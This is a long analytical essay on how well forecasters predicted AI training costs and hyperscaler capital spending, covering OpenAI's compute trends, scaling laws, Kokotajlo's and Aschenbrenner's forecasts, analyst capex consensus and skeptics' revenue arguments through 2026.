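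Anthropic said that most of its Claude models in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP for training, so some may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably had. He considered 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of them, which would cost about $500 million at the lower rate. He also concluded that he had overestimated the compute for the mid-sized Opus 4 models by a factor of about four. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Other developers' models may therefore need larger runs.

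Even Anthropic seems to have expected its training runs to grow faster than they did. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that future models would be much bigger (note by Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). Most of the next year's models still used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

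Kaplan credits better algorithms. Reinforcement learning also let developers improve a model without repeating the first and usually largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, from 3.5 to 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text, but their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities rose from 130 to 140. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with o3's 149. Anthropic tested the models under different conditions, which could explain small differences in score but is less likely to explain a 12-point gap.

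OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered GPT model until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5 by Epoch AI's estimate. Continuing this pattern would have taken 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Finishing that run in 90 days would have required about 390,000 H100s, slightly more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024. OpenAI also had less reason to try, since GPT-4.5 had disappointed many users.

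The tournament teams that expected better algorithms to hold down the cost of the largest run were partly right. Developers used some of the savings to make their runs smaller. But they also used a lot of compute on experiments to find better algorithms, and the cost of a final run doesn't include those experiments.

A forecast of AI spending based on the cost of one training run could therefore be much further off than the forecast of that cost. The superforecasters' median of $35 million for the end of 2024 was too low by a factor of about five to seven. By Cottier and colleagues' figures, developing a model takes at most about four times the compute of its final run, so someone who used the median to estimate a leading developer's whole compute bill would have arrived at $140 million. OpenAI's bill for 2024 was about $7 billion, 50 times as much. Nobody in the tournament made that calculation,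 but anyone who treated training runs as the main reason to buy AI chips would have made a similar error.

With these fleets, companies could also suddenly return to larger training runs. In principle, Anthropic could have performed about 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days using all the computing hardware available to it at the end of 2025. That is thirty times the 10^26 operations that most of its models stayed below. Epoch AI made a similar point about OpenAI, whose available compute had grown much faster than the compute used in its training runs.

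### What limits the sharing

A developer can't combine all its machines that way. One server or a small group of servers can answer a customer without the others, but in training, thousands of chips must exchange results after every step, and a slow connection delays them all. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the network linking the servers makes up 19 percent of a training cluster's price, or 23 percent of the price of the servers alone. An owner who had bought $10 billion worth of servers without such a network would therefore have to spend about $2.3 billion more to prepare them for a single large run. Large models need fast connections for inference too, so the actual added cost is probably smaller.

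Location also matters, because companies spread their inference machines over many sites, while a training run is easiest to carry out in one place. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with fourfold for OpenAI's whole fleet. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that the compute used for a single model was well below the total available because the work was hard to divide up.

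Customers and training compete for the same chips, so the cost of sharing depends on how busy the chips are. In 2024, OpenAI earned about $2 for each dollar it spent on compute for inference. If it had taken $100 million worth of compute from customers it could not serve elsewhere and used it for a training run, it would have given up about $200 million in sales. Some of that loss would have come slowly, since subscribers rarely cancel over a few days of poor service. If the chips had otherwise been idle, the run would have cost little more than its electricity, about $9 million. Small experiments can use spare hours more easily than a run that needs a whole cluster for three months.

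Spare machine hours were scarce in 2026. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and Anthropic later bought $5 billion of compute at short notice. Under those conditions, a large training run costs its developer more than the run's share of the hardware cost.

AI developers can still take machines from other users for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. But You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the three developers' compute quadrupled every year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to the whole in about three years. Their growth has to slow before then unless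 chip production speeds up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes such a speed-up as difficult because AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

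## What signs of the surge were visible before ChatGPT?

Before 30 November 2022, there was good evidence available that companies would spend more on AI, but very little about when spending would rise or by how much. There was also good evidence against a surge, and some of it was a better guide to 2023 than the evidence for one.

### Brockman's testimony to Congress

On 26 June 2018, six weeks after OpenAI published the 2012–2018 compute trend, Brockman told two House subcommittees that OpenAI expected the trend to last five more years. According to the House transcript, he compared the growth in compute to a phone battery whose life grows from a day to 800 years, and then to 100 million years five years later. The increase over those five years would be 125,000-fold.

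Brockman's written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, was more cautious. It also predicted that the trend would continue, but for the five-year period it predicted only "substantial increases in compute each year". GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than five years after the hearing, used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That is roughly a thousandth of the increase Brockman described to the subcommittees. Spread over five years, it still averages 2.6-fold growth a year, although nearly all of it came at the end.

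Neither version explained who would pay. Brockman mostly gave technical reasons, such as the more than 45 startups designing AI hardware, though he also wrote that investment was rising because companies could quickly turn AI advances into products. A reader could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI meant to buy much more compute, but it was then a small nonprofit. Brockman testified in court years later that it had spent about $30 million on computing in 2017 (Quartz, 2026).

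OpenAI's remark that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware was little help in predicting when AI investment would surge or by how much. It showed that far more spending was possible, but gave no reason to think anyone would want to spend that much.

OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found that "AI winters", periods when enthusiasm and funding collapsed, had little effect on the compute used for training. This is weak evidence that companies would keep raising their budgets in a downturn, because compute doubled only about every two years before 2012, roughly as fast as chips improved.

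In 2019 Brockman was still telling audiences that compute had grown tenfold every year since 2012, as VentureBeat (2019) reported. By then AlphaGo Zero was nearly two years old, and no known training run had clearly used more compute.

### Microsoft's investment in 2019

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was better evidence, because it involved actual money. In July 2019 Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion and build new supercomputing technology with OpenAI on Azure. The sum was 100 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, but it had to cover several years of work.

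In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed the money because its increasingly powerful systems required "a lot of capital for computational power". It added, "The most obvious way to cover costs is to build a product." OpenAI rejected this option because it would change the company's focus. It planned to license its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

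A reader in 2019 could therefore have seen that a leading developer's main need was money for compute, and that a cloud company with a very large balance sheet was willing to supply some of it. Both became central to the later surge. But anyone who took OpenAI at its word would have thought a consumer product like ChatGPT unlikely.

### The scaling laws of 2020

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and several OpenAI researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls along a smooth curve as compute increases. Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen began when GPT-3 came out that May, gives the version of the curve fitted to the GPT-3 models:

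loss = 2.57 × *C*^−0.048

Here *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10 percent. The table starts from GPT-3, using Branwen's estimate that it cost about $5 million to train, and keeps the price of compute constant:

| Compute | Predicted loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | $5 million |
| 10 times GPT-3 | 1.55 | $50 million |
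| 100 times GPT-3 | 1.39 | $500 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 1.24 | $5 billion |

With such a curve, a company could estimate how well a model would predict text before paying to train it, which made a very large training run less risky. The curve couldn't show what customers would pay for a model with a loss of 1.39. Branwen wrote that he didn't know what such models would be able to do and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did either.

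He argued that the last small reductions in loss would be the most valuable. A model can guess common words without understanding much, but it needs something like reasoning to predict the outcome of an argument or a story. He cited as evidence his estimate that GPT-3 had about half the loss of GPT-2, along with its far greater abilities. But he seems to have compared GPT-2's loss in bits with GPT-3's in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the improvement was only about a quarter. This correction helps his case, because it means the next thousandfold increase in compute would bring a slightly larger improvement than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 that had impressed him.

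"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also warned that its curves for compute and data contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute, so at least one of them had to fail near there. The paper said this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. GPT-4 later used about 24 times the estimated amount.

### What Branwen expected companies to spend

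Branwen thought GPT-3 was expensive only by the standards of AI research. He estimated that models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million, which was well within existing budgets, and he expected developers to scale up GPT-3 by a factor of 100 to 1,000. GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, within his price range. It used 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, a little less than he expected, but in 2025 Grok 4 used more than 1,000 times as much.

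He also described how spending might keep rising. OpenAI had set up a for-profit company that could take investors' money. If larger models worked, the results would attract more money for still larger models.

Yet Branwen thought an arms race unlikely. Google and DeepMind had the chips, the staff and the money, but in his view they didn't believe that scaling up simple methods would be enough. His proposed test was whether organizations beyond the few already working on very large models would start building them. In October 2020 he noted that nobody had come close to matching GPT-3.

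The best-known advocate of scaling expected larger training runs but not a general surge in spending. His figures were for single runs, and he did not estimate what companies would spend on data centers.

### The flat record and the rising chip sales

The strongest evidence against a surge was Lyzhov's finding that the largest training run had grown by less than one doubling from 2018 to 2021. He estimated that staying on the old trend would have required a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's, and no developer was known to have paid for a run close to that size.

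The finding depended partly on a disputed estimate for AlphaStar. DeepMind had written that it trained AlphaStar for 14 days on Google's own AI chips, "using 16 TPUs for each agent". In the comments on *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a reader pointed to an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which assumed that all 600 agents had trained for the full 14 days. That was enough for the trend to have roughly continued. Lyzhov replied that DeepMind had added the agents one after another, and he used figures from its later scientific paper to get 2 × 10^23. Another commenter found that he had confused single chips with boards of several chips. Correcting this lowered the estimate to 6 × 10^22, a fortieth of the highest, and strengthened Lyzhov's conclusion.

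Other comments were about money. One reader asked what anyone had earned to pay for GPT-3's training, which cost $5 million to $12 million, and argued that research money was finite, so even larger models would need a purpose. This was a fair question in 2021. OpenAI had begun charging developers for GPT-3 in October 2020, and in March 2021 it reported that more than 300 applications were using the model. It published no sales figures, and its 2022 revenue of $28 million became public only later.

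Nvidia's data-center sales rose from $2.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2019 to $10.6 billion in the one that ended in January 2022. Part of the increase came from Mellanox, a network-equipment maker that Nvidia bought in 2020, and customers used some of the chips for work other than AI. Even so, sales more than tripled over almost the same three years in which the largest training run less than doubled in size. Anyone who compared the two could have seen that the size of the largest run was a poor measure of how much companies were spending on AI.

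A shortage of chips may also have kept the record flat. Lohn and Musser reported in January 2022 that excess demand had pushed GPU prices to two or three times retail. But many of the buyers were gamers and cryptocurrency miners. One of Lyzhov's commenters relayed Branwen's suggestion that disruptions to supply and demand might be holding back larger runs only temporarily.

### Kokotajlo's scenario

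In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published a year-by-year story of the near future. It came closer to the later boom than anything else written at the time. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, warned that he fully expected events to diverge from it quickly. The table compares what he wrote about money with what happened:

| Year | Kokotajlo's scenario | Outcome |
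|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People pay for chatbots because they are fun | ChatGPT launched free in November; subscriptions began in February 2023 |
| 2023 | The largest runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars | GPT-4 cost $40 million, or $109 million at rental prices |
| 2023 | Revenue repays training costs within a year or so | OpenAI took in about $0.8 billion |
| 2024 | No substantially larger runs, and the hype begins to fade | Larger runs took place, and hyperscaler capital expenditure rose 56% |
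| 2026 | Capital pours in, and chips are scarce again | Hyperscaler capital expenditure is rising by about 87%, and Microsoft can't meet demand |

Kokotajlo was the only one of these forecasters to describe ordinary people paying for chatbots. The day after publishing, he added market figures he had just learned of. Chatbots in China had 10 million active users and brought in $420 million a year. An article put the world market at about $2 billion and projected growth of about 30 percent a year. He predicted faster growth. At 30 percent a year, the market would have reached about $7.4 billion in 2026, less than OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter alone. So there was public evidence in 2021 that people would pay for chatbots, but it implied a fairly small business.

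*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) is an interview in which Kokotajlo looked back at the scenario. Collier credited him with predicting training costs above $100 million in 2023. That is correct for GPT-4 at rental prices but not for its run cost, and "hundreds of millions" is too high by either measure. She also pointed out that some larger models did appear in 2024, and that he had expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did.

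His figures for training costs depended partly on Cotra's spending path. He told Collier that he had been reading her work and extrapolating its trends. But he correctly expected developers to be a little less willing to spend by 2025 than she thought.

The scenario included no figure for the industry's total spending. It also placed a lull in 2024, when spending was speeding up. An investor who followed it would have bought in 2022 and sold too early.

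### New companies and products in 2022

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen noted that by the spring of 2022, several organizations had built their own versions of GPT-3, and Google, DeepMind and Facebook had built very large models. He wrote that all three had also invested heavily in chips that would soon come into use. He expected $10 million training runs to become an ordinary operating expense within two years.

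Investors were also funding new developers. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. The second round was more than 100 times the cost of training GPT-3. However, most of that money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and people connected with it, and FTX went bankrupt that November, so the round was weaker evidence of a surge than its size suggested.

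GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers built on OpenAI's technology, went on general sale in June 2022 for $10 a month. It showed that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, could turn a language model into a subscription product. But to bring in $1 billion a year, it would have needed more than 8 million subscribers, about a tenth of GitHub's registered users at the time. So even a forecaster who expected Copilot to do very well could have seen no reason to predict hundreds of billions of dollars of construction.

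Branwen thought the largest companies were too afraid of bad publicity to offer such models directly to the public, and would instead use them behind the scenes to rank search results or answer questions. He later added a note calling this his most important wrong prediction.

### The downturn of 2022

The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to almost 4 percent in November. Higher rates make distant profits less valuable. At 1 percent interest, $100 due in ten years is worth about $91 now, but at 4 percent only about $68. The increase should have discouraged investment in AI products that might take years to earn anything.

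Technology shares fell sharply, and in November Meta announced that it would lay off 11,000 people. Several of the tournament's teams cited the downturn as a reason for low forecasts. Branwen wrote in May that venture investment was "shutting down for a while". He saw no good reason for a company as rich as Google to cut its AI research, but thought it might do so anyway.

Nvidia's growth had slowed as well. In the quarter that ended in October 2022, its data-center sales were 31 percent higher than a year earlier but only 1 percent higher than in the previous quarter.

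Interest rates were the weaker part of this evidence. The hyperscalers paid for nearly all their construction from their own cash until 2024, so the cost of borrowing hardly limited them. Falling share prices mattered more because they pressured managers to cut spending, as they soon did at Meta.

On 26 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT, Meta told investors that it planned $34 billion to $39 billion of capital expenditure for 2023, with AI capacity accounting for nearly all of the increase. This was the clearest public sign that a hyperscaler was already expanding its data centers for AI. Meta wanted the capacity mainly to choose posts and advertisements for its users, not to run chatbots. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. Meta then reduced its plans and spent $28.1 billion in 2023.

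### Timing and size

Nvidia's sales and Meta's plan were the best evidence that spending on AI would rise, because both showed companies already buying machines for AI at scale. Microsoft's investment and the scaling laws helped explain why a developer might want far more compute. Almost nothing public indicated which year spending would take off. The downturn was the most useful evidence about timing, since it correctly suggested that 2023 would be a weak year.

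Kokotajlo got several dates nearly right, but he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. In a later note, Branwen calls ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race, and argues that nobody can predict such moments. OpenAI had been selling similar models for months, and he thinks nobody, even inside the company, realized how popular a slightly better one with a convenient website would be. Yet in a 2020 essay he had asked whether any organization would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment and invest aggressively. Readers of that essay could have known what sort of event might start a surge, but not when it would happen.

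A forecaster could have roughly estimated the size of the surge by extending existing trends. Nvidia's data-center sales grew about 54 percent a year from early 2019 to early 2022. Five more years at that rate would have brought them to about $91 billion a year. Doubling this to allow for buildings, power and other equipment gives about $180 billion, a little over a third of the roughly $500 billion hyperscalers are spending on AI in 2026.

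Extrapolating the hyperscalers' total capital expenditure would have given a closer forecast. If it had kept growing at its 2020 to 2022 pace, it would have reached about $427 billion in 2026, or 55 percent of Vanguard's figure. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have made this forecast from the companies' accounts, but only by ignoring the slump of 2022 and assuming that other spending would replace Amazon's warehouse building.

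## Did forecasters who had seen ChatGPT do better?

Forecasters who knew about ChatGPT generally came closer than those who didn't, but most of them still guessed much too low, so not knowing about ChatGPT explains only part of the earlier errors. For example, in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, the debt research firm CreditSights estimated that the five largest hyperscalers would spend about $602 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. By February 2026, it had raised its estimate to about $750 billion.

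### Estimates for 2026

In *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (2025), Chalfin and Pugh of CreditSights assumed growth of 36 percent. In January they raised their spending estimate slightly, to $620 billion, and within weeks they added another $130 billion after the companies announced their plans for the year. Chalfin and Pugh (2026) wrote in *Raising Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* that the plans of Alphabet and Amazon "blew away" CreditSights' estimates, which had already been well above the *consensus*, the average of financial analysts' forecasts.

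The consensus moved even further. Goldman Sachs compiled all the figures below, which appear in its *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) and *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), Cingari's *AI Overdrive* (2026), and Kharkov's *Analysts see U.S. hyperscalers spending $755 billion on capex in 2026* (2026).

| Date of estimate | Consensus for 2026, billions of dollars | CreditSights, billions of dollars |
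|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 465 | – |
| November 2025 | – | 602 |
| December 2025 | 527 | – |
| January 2026 | 540 | 620 |
| February 2026 | 667 | 750 |
| Between February and August 2026 | 755 | – |
| August 2026 | 794 | – |

The consensus rose by 71 percent in ten months, and the largest jump came when the companies announced their plans. The analysts were largely repeating what the companies had told them. But the companies also underestimated their own spending. Measured at the midpoint of each range, the spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta grew by about 13 percent between January and October.

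### Three low estimates in a row

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied growth of roughly 20 percent for the year, according to Goldman Sachs. Actual growth exceeded 50 percent both times. The table applies the expected growth rates for those years to Vanguard's spending series and adds the January consensus for 2026:

| Year | Growth expected in January | Actual growth | Shortfall, billions of dollars | Shortfall as share of actual spending |
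|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 20% | 56% | 56 | 23% |
| 2025 | About 20% | 73% | 127 | 30% |
| 2026 | About 31% | 87% (estimate) | 237 | 30% |

Forecast errors roughly doubled each year in dollars. As a share of spending, they grew and then stayed the same. Analysts raised their growth forecast for 2026, but actual growth rose too.

Small yearly errors also add up. An analyst who expected 20 percent growth in each of the three years would have forecast $266 billion for 2026, about a third of the likely total. That error is smaller than the one the 2022 superforecasters made about the largest training run, but larger than the error from extending the hyperscalers' spending growth from before ChatGPT, which gives $427 billion.

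For 2024, analysts expected spending to pick up, but far less than it did. For 2025 and 2026, they assumed growth would soon slow. In late 2025, they expected it to fall from 75 percent a year to 25 percent by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, growth at the four largest companies was 84 percent, by Fitzgerald's count. The market research firm Dell'Oro made a similar error. Early in 2025, it expected the world's yearly spending on data centers to pass $1 trillion by 2029, as CIO Dive reported. A year later, it had moved that date up to 2026, according to longform.social (2026).

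Analysts could have done better by assuming that spending would grow each year at the previous year's rate. That rule gives $377 billion for 2025 and $718 billion for 2026, both within 10 percent of the totals. It fails badly for 2024, because spending had fallen slightly in 2023, and it will fail again when the boom ends. So it is reasonable to expect a slowdown in any single year. The analysts erred by expecting a sharp slowdown two years in a row, with little evidence that one had begun.

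Unlike Carey or Cotra, these forecasters didn't derive a limit from what companies could afford. Goldman Sachs thought in December 2025 that supply shortages or impatient investors would stop the hyperscalers before a lack of money did.

Vanguard's consensus forecast also levels off in later years, with spending rising to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Analysts are already raising their figures for 2027. TrendForce, another research firm, recently raised its forecast for 2027 spending growth at nine American and Chinese companies from 50 to 60 percent, which would bring their spending above $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

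### Aschenbrenner's high forecast

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that worldwide investment in AI would roughly double every year. Many readers found the forecast extravagant. He estimated investment of about $150 billion for 2024 by starting with Nvidia's data-center sales, which were approaching $100 billion a year, and adding spending on other chips, buildings and power.

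The best figures to score him against come from Goldman Sachs, which estimates that the world will invest about $1 trillion in AI in 2026, and $1.8 trillion in total since 2022:

| Year | Aschenbrenner's projection | Later estimate or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $275 billion (implied) | $400 billion to $600 billion |
| 2026 | $500 billion | About $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | About $1.7 trillion (forecast) |
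| 2030 | $8 trillion | About $1.6 trillion (older forecast) |

Aschenbrenner gave no figure for 2025, so the table assumes steady growth between his figures for 2024 and 2026. The estimate of actual investment in 2025 is also indirect. Goldman Sachs' totals leave about $800 billion for 2023 to 2025 combined, and the range for 2025 assumes that world investment rose in proportion to the hyperscalers' spending.

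Aschenbrenner's forecast seemed extravagant but was too low by about half. Goldman Sachs's figure may overstate AI spending, because it includes everything the hyperscalers spend above their 2022 level. But even if only two-thirds of their 2026 spending goes to AI, these five American companies alone are investing the $500 billion that Aschenbrenner expected from the whole world. The chipmaker AMD also guessed low, though it had good reason to be optimistic. Aschenbrenner calculated that its forecast for AI chip sales implied total AI spending of more than $700 billion in 2027.

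His revenue forecast was less accurate. He thought a company such as Google or Microsoft might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, and that this would persuade large companies to invest far more. For example, he imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paying $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would bring in $140 billion a year. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a review written largely by an AI model, called revenue his clearest miss. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined annual rate of $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but much of it came from business customers and coding tools.

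Companies invested about twice as much as Aschenbrenner expected, even though AI revenue grew more slowly than he expected. He correctly predicted that investment would outpace revenue but underestimated by how much.

His later figures now look too high. Goldman Sachs' forecast that AI investment will reach 1.4 percent of world GDP implies $1.7 trillion for 2028. His $8 trillion for 2030 would be about 6 percent of world GDP. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026), which used data from March, forecasts $1.6 trillion for 2030. That is probably too low, since the report put 2026 investment at only $765 billion.

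### The skeptics' case about revenue

Other people looked at the same spending and doubted that anyone would earn it back. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, first made this argument in September 2023. He updated it in June 2024 in Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question*, using a simple formula:

required revenue = Nvidia's yearly data-center sales × 2 × 2

Cahn doubled Nvidia's chip sales to cover the rest of the data center, since chips make up about half of its cost. He doubled the result to allow the business that buys the computing power a gross margin of 50 percent. By this calculation, if Nvidia sells $150 billion of chips in a year, AI products must eventually bring in $600 billion to justify them. Cahn subtracted about $100 billion of revenue that he thought companies might earn and found a gap of $500 billion, four times as large as nine months earlier. His revenue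 estimate was generous, because he credited Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta with $10 billion each when OpenAI, the leading seller, had annualized revenue of only $3.4 billion.

Cahn's $600 billion is the revenue that one year's equipment must produce over its whole life, so comparing it with one year's AI revenue, as people often do, overstates the gap.

He also gave reasons why owners of AI data centers might do worse than owners of railroads. A railroad can charge high prices where it has the only tracks, but computing power is much the same whoever sells it, so competition may push prices down to running costs. Each new generation of chips also makes the old one less valuable.

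Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024), published the same month, examined whether the more than $1 trillion that companies were set to spend on AI in coming years would pay off. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expected only limited benefits to the American economy over ten years. Jim Covello, a senior Goldman Sachs analyst, argued that the technology couldn't solve problems complex enough to justify its cost. Three of the bank's other experts were more optimistic.

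Companies can keep making a bad investment for years, so none of this implies that spending would soon stop. But Cahn and Covello also expected a slowdown. Cahn predicted "a final surge in demand" for Nvidia's next chip. By the middle of 2026, his own formula implied that Nvidia's sales had reached about $375 billion a year, two and a half times their 2024 level. In December 2025, Cahn's *AI in 2026* predicted a "Year of Delays" for data centers. Some delays occurred, including at Microsoft, but he acknowledged in July that spending had accelerated.

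Covello had expected weak share prices to force the hyperscalers to cut back. *At some point you've got to make money* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he admitted he had been wrong about this and about consumers, whose adoption of AI he called "magnificent". He attributed the continued spending to fear of missing out. He kept his main argument, saying that profits were now further away because companies had spent so much more.

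### Whether the spending will pay

The cloud companies' results for the third quarter of 2026 are the best evidence that the investment will pay off. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion, and Google Cloud made $11.1 billion on $30.7 billion, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉* (Yicai, 2026). Microsoft's business customers had committed to $677 billion of future purchases, 73 percent more than a year earlier. Anthropic's sales covered 96 percent of its costs in the first nine months of the year, which would have seemed very unlikely when Cahn and Covello first wrote.

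However, cloud profits look better during a construction boom than they will later, because most of the depreciation on the new equipment is still to come. Alphabet's capital expenditure that quarter was $51.4 billion. Servers and network equipment make up 65 percent of its technical infrastructure. If they made up the same share of that spending, and Alphabet depreciates them over six years, four such quarters would add about $5.6 billion to the costs of each later quarter. That is half of Google Cloud's current quarterly profit, although some of the machines serve Google's search engine and other products.

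The free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta has already fallen by 70 percent in a year, to $62 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that worries about spending helped cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies. According to Parekh (2026) in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, worldwide AI debt issuance had fallen from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. The hyperscalers borrowed heavily again soon afterwards. Falling share prices and scarcer credit show that investors are worried, but they are weak evidence about what the data centers will eventually earn.

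Cahn's formula gives a more direct test. In *AI’s $1.5T Question* (2026), Cahn estimated that the equipment bought since ChatGPT's release must bring in about $3 trillion over its life, or $500 billion a year for six years. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about a fifth of that annual amount, and other companies' AI products add an unknown amount. If the two developers' combined sales tripled every year, they would reach $500 billion a year in less than a year and a half. But if the hyperscalers spend $1.1 trillion in 2027, most of it on AI, the $3 trillion requirement will rise by up to $2.2 trillion.

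Cahn now sees a clearer path to that revenue than he did in 2023, because programmers pay so much for AI. His assumed margin also looks attainable, though the required volume of sales is harder to reach. The margin requires $2 of sales for every dollar of compute, which is close to what Anthropic earned in the second and third quarters of 2026, even with the cost of training included.

George Lee of Goldman Sachs, who is more optimistic than Covello, expects total spending on AI infrastructure to reach $7 trillion to $8 trillion. He thinks companies can't earn that back just by taking existing profits from one another, so AI would have to create new economic activity. Lee and Covello agree that the outcome depends on whether the businesses that buy AI make or save money with it. Lichtenberg cites research in which 95 percent of organizations had seen no return from their AI trials. Anthropic's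 revenue is better evidence, since few customers would raise their spending ninefold in a year for a product they found useless. But many customers may still be experimenting, and they have signed contracts for very little of what Anthropic needs to sell.

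## Which of the mistakes could have been avoided?

Five assumptions made spending on AI look more limited than it was: that research budgets would supply the money, that each training run would have to pay for its own hardware, that AI products would earn little, that cloud companies would not compete with one another over AI, and that nobody would borrow on a large scale. Forecasters had enough published information to avoid the first two and to see that companies could borrow. The revenue and the competition were much harder to foresee, especially their size and timing.

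No forecaster made all five assumptions. Cotra, for example, counted both cash and credit.

### Three tests

A forecaster could have avoided a mistake if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Was the relevant evidence public when the forecaster wrote?
2. Did anyone at the time draw the right conclusion from it?
3. Could a forecaster have seen that the evidence mattered without knowing about later events?

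Public evidence against a forecast doesn't by itself show that the mistake could have been avoided. In 2021 anyone could have read that chatbots in China earned $420 million a year, but that was one market figure among thousands, and it stands out now because of ChatGPT. Finding someone who was right doesn't show it either, because among many forecasters somebody will be right by luck.

The date of the forecast matters too. Carey, writing in July 2018, could not have known that Microsoft would invest in OpenAI a year later, while the tournament's participants could use everything published up to October 2022.

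A forecaster may also foresee where money will come from without foreseeing how much or when, so the table separates the three:

| Assumption | Public evidence | Right at the time | Clear without later events | What a forecaster could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budgets supply the money | Yes | Cotra | Yes | Source and rough size |
| Each run pays for its own hardware | Yes | OpenAI | Yes | Sharing and its rough effect |
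| AI products earn little | Some | Kokotajlo, in part | Only in part | That people would pay |
| Cloud companies don't race | Little | One tournament team, in part | No | A possibility |
| Nobody borrows on a large scale | Yes | Cotra, in part | Only in part | How much companies could borrow |

### Verdicts on the five assumptions

Carey could have avoided using research budgets as the ceiling on spending. He checked Google's research spending against its parent company's annual report for 2017, and the same report showed a combined $139 billion in reserves and yearly operating cash flow, seven times his ceiling. Two years later, Cotra based her limit on cash and credit. But neither of them could have learned from the accounts when a company would want to spend that much.

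The assumption about hardware was the easiest mistake to avoid. OpenAI had pointed out in the post Carey was analyzing that a training run cost much less than its hardware, and a forecaster could have estimated the run's share of the hardware cost from the machines' useful life. The only unknown was how many future customers would share the machines.

Forecasters could have foreseen some product revenue but not how much. OpenAI was already charging for GPT-3 and Microsoft for GitHub Copilot, but even OpenAI underestimated its sales for 2023 and 2024 by a factor of four.

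People who knew about ChatGPT still made this mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

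Half of these respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts of how well AI would do on tests were also mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, they expected a top score of 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Even so, their revenue forecast was only about half of what customers paid. Forecasters in 2022 had neither ChatGPT nor a record of fast-growing sales to go on, so they probably couldn't have estimated revenue well.

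Cotra finished third in that survey, which suggests that her fairly good forecast of training costs wasn't only luck.

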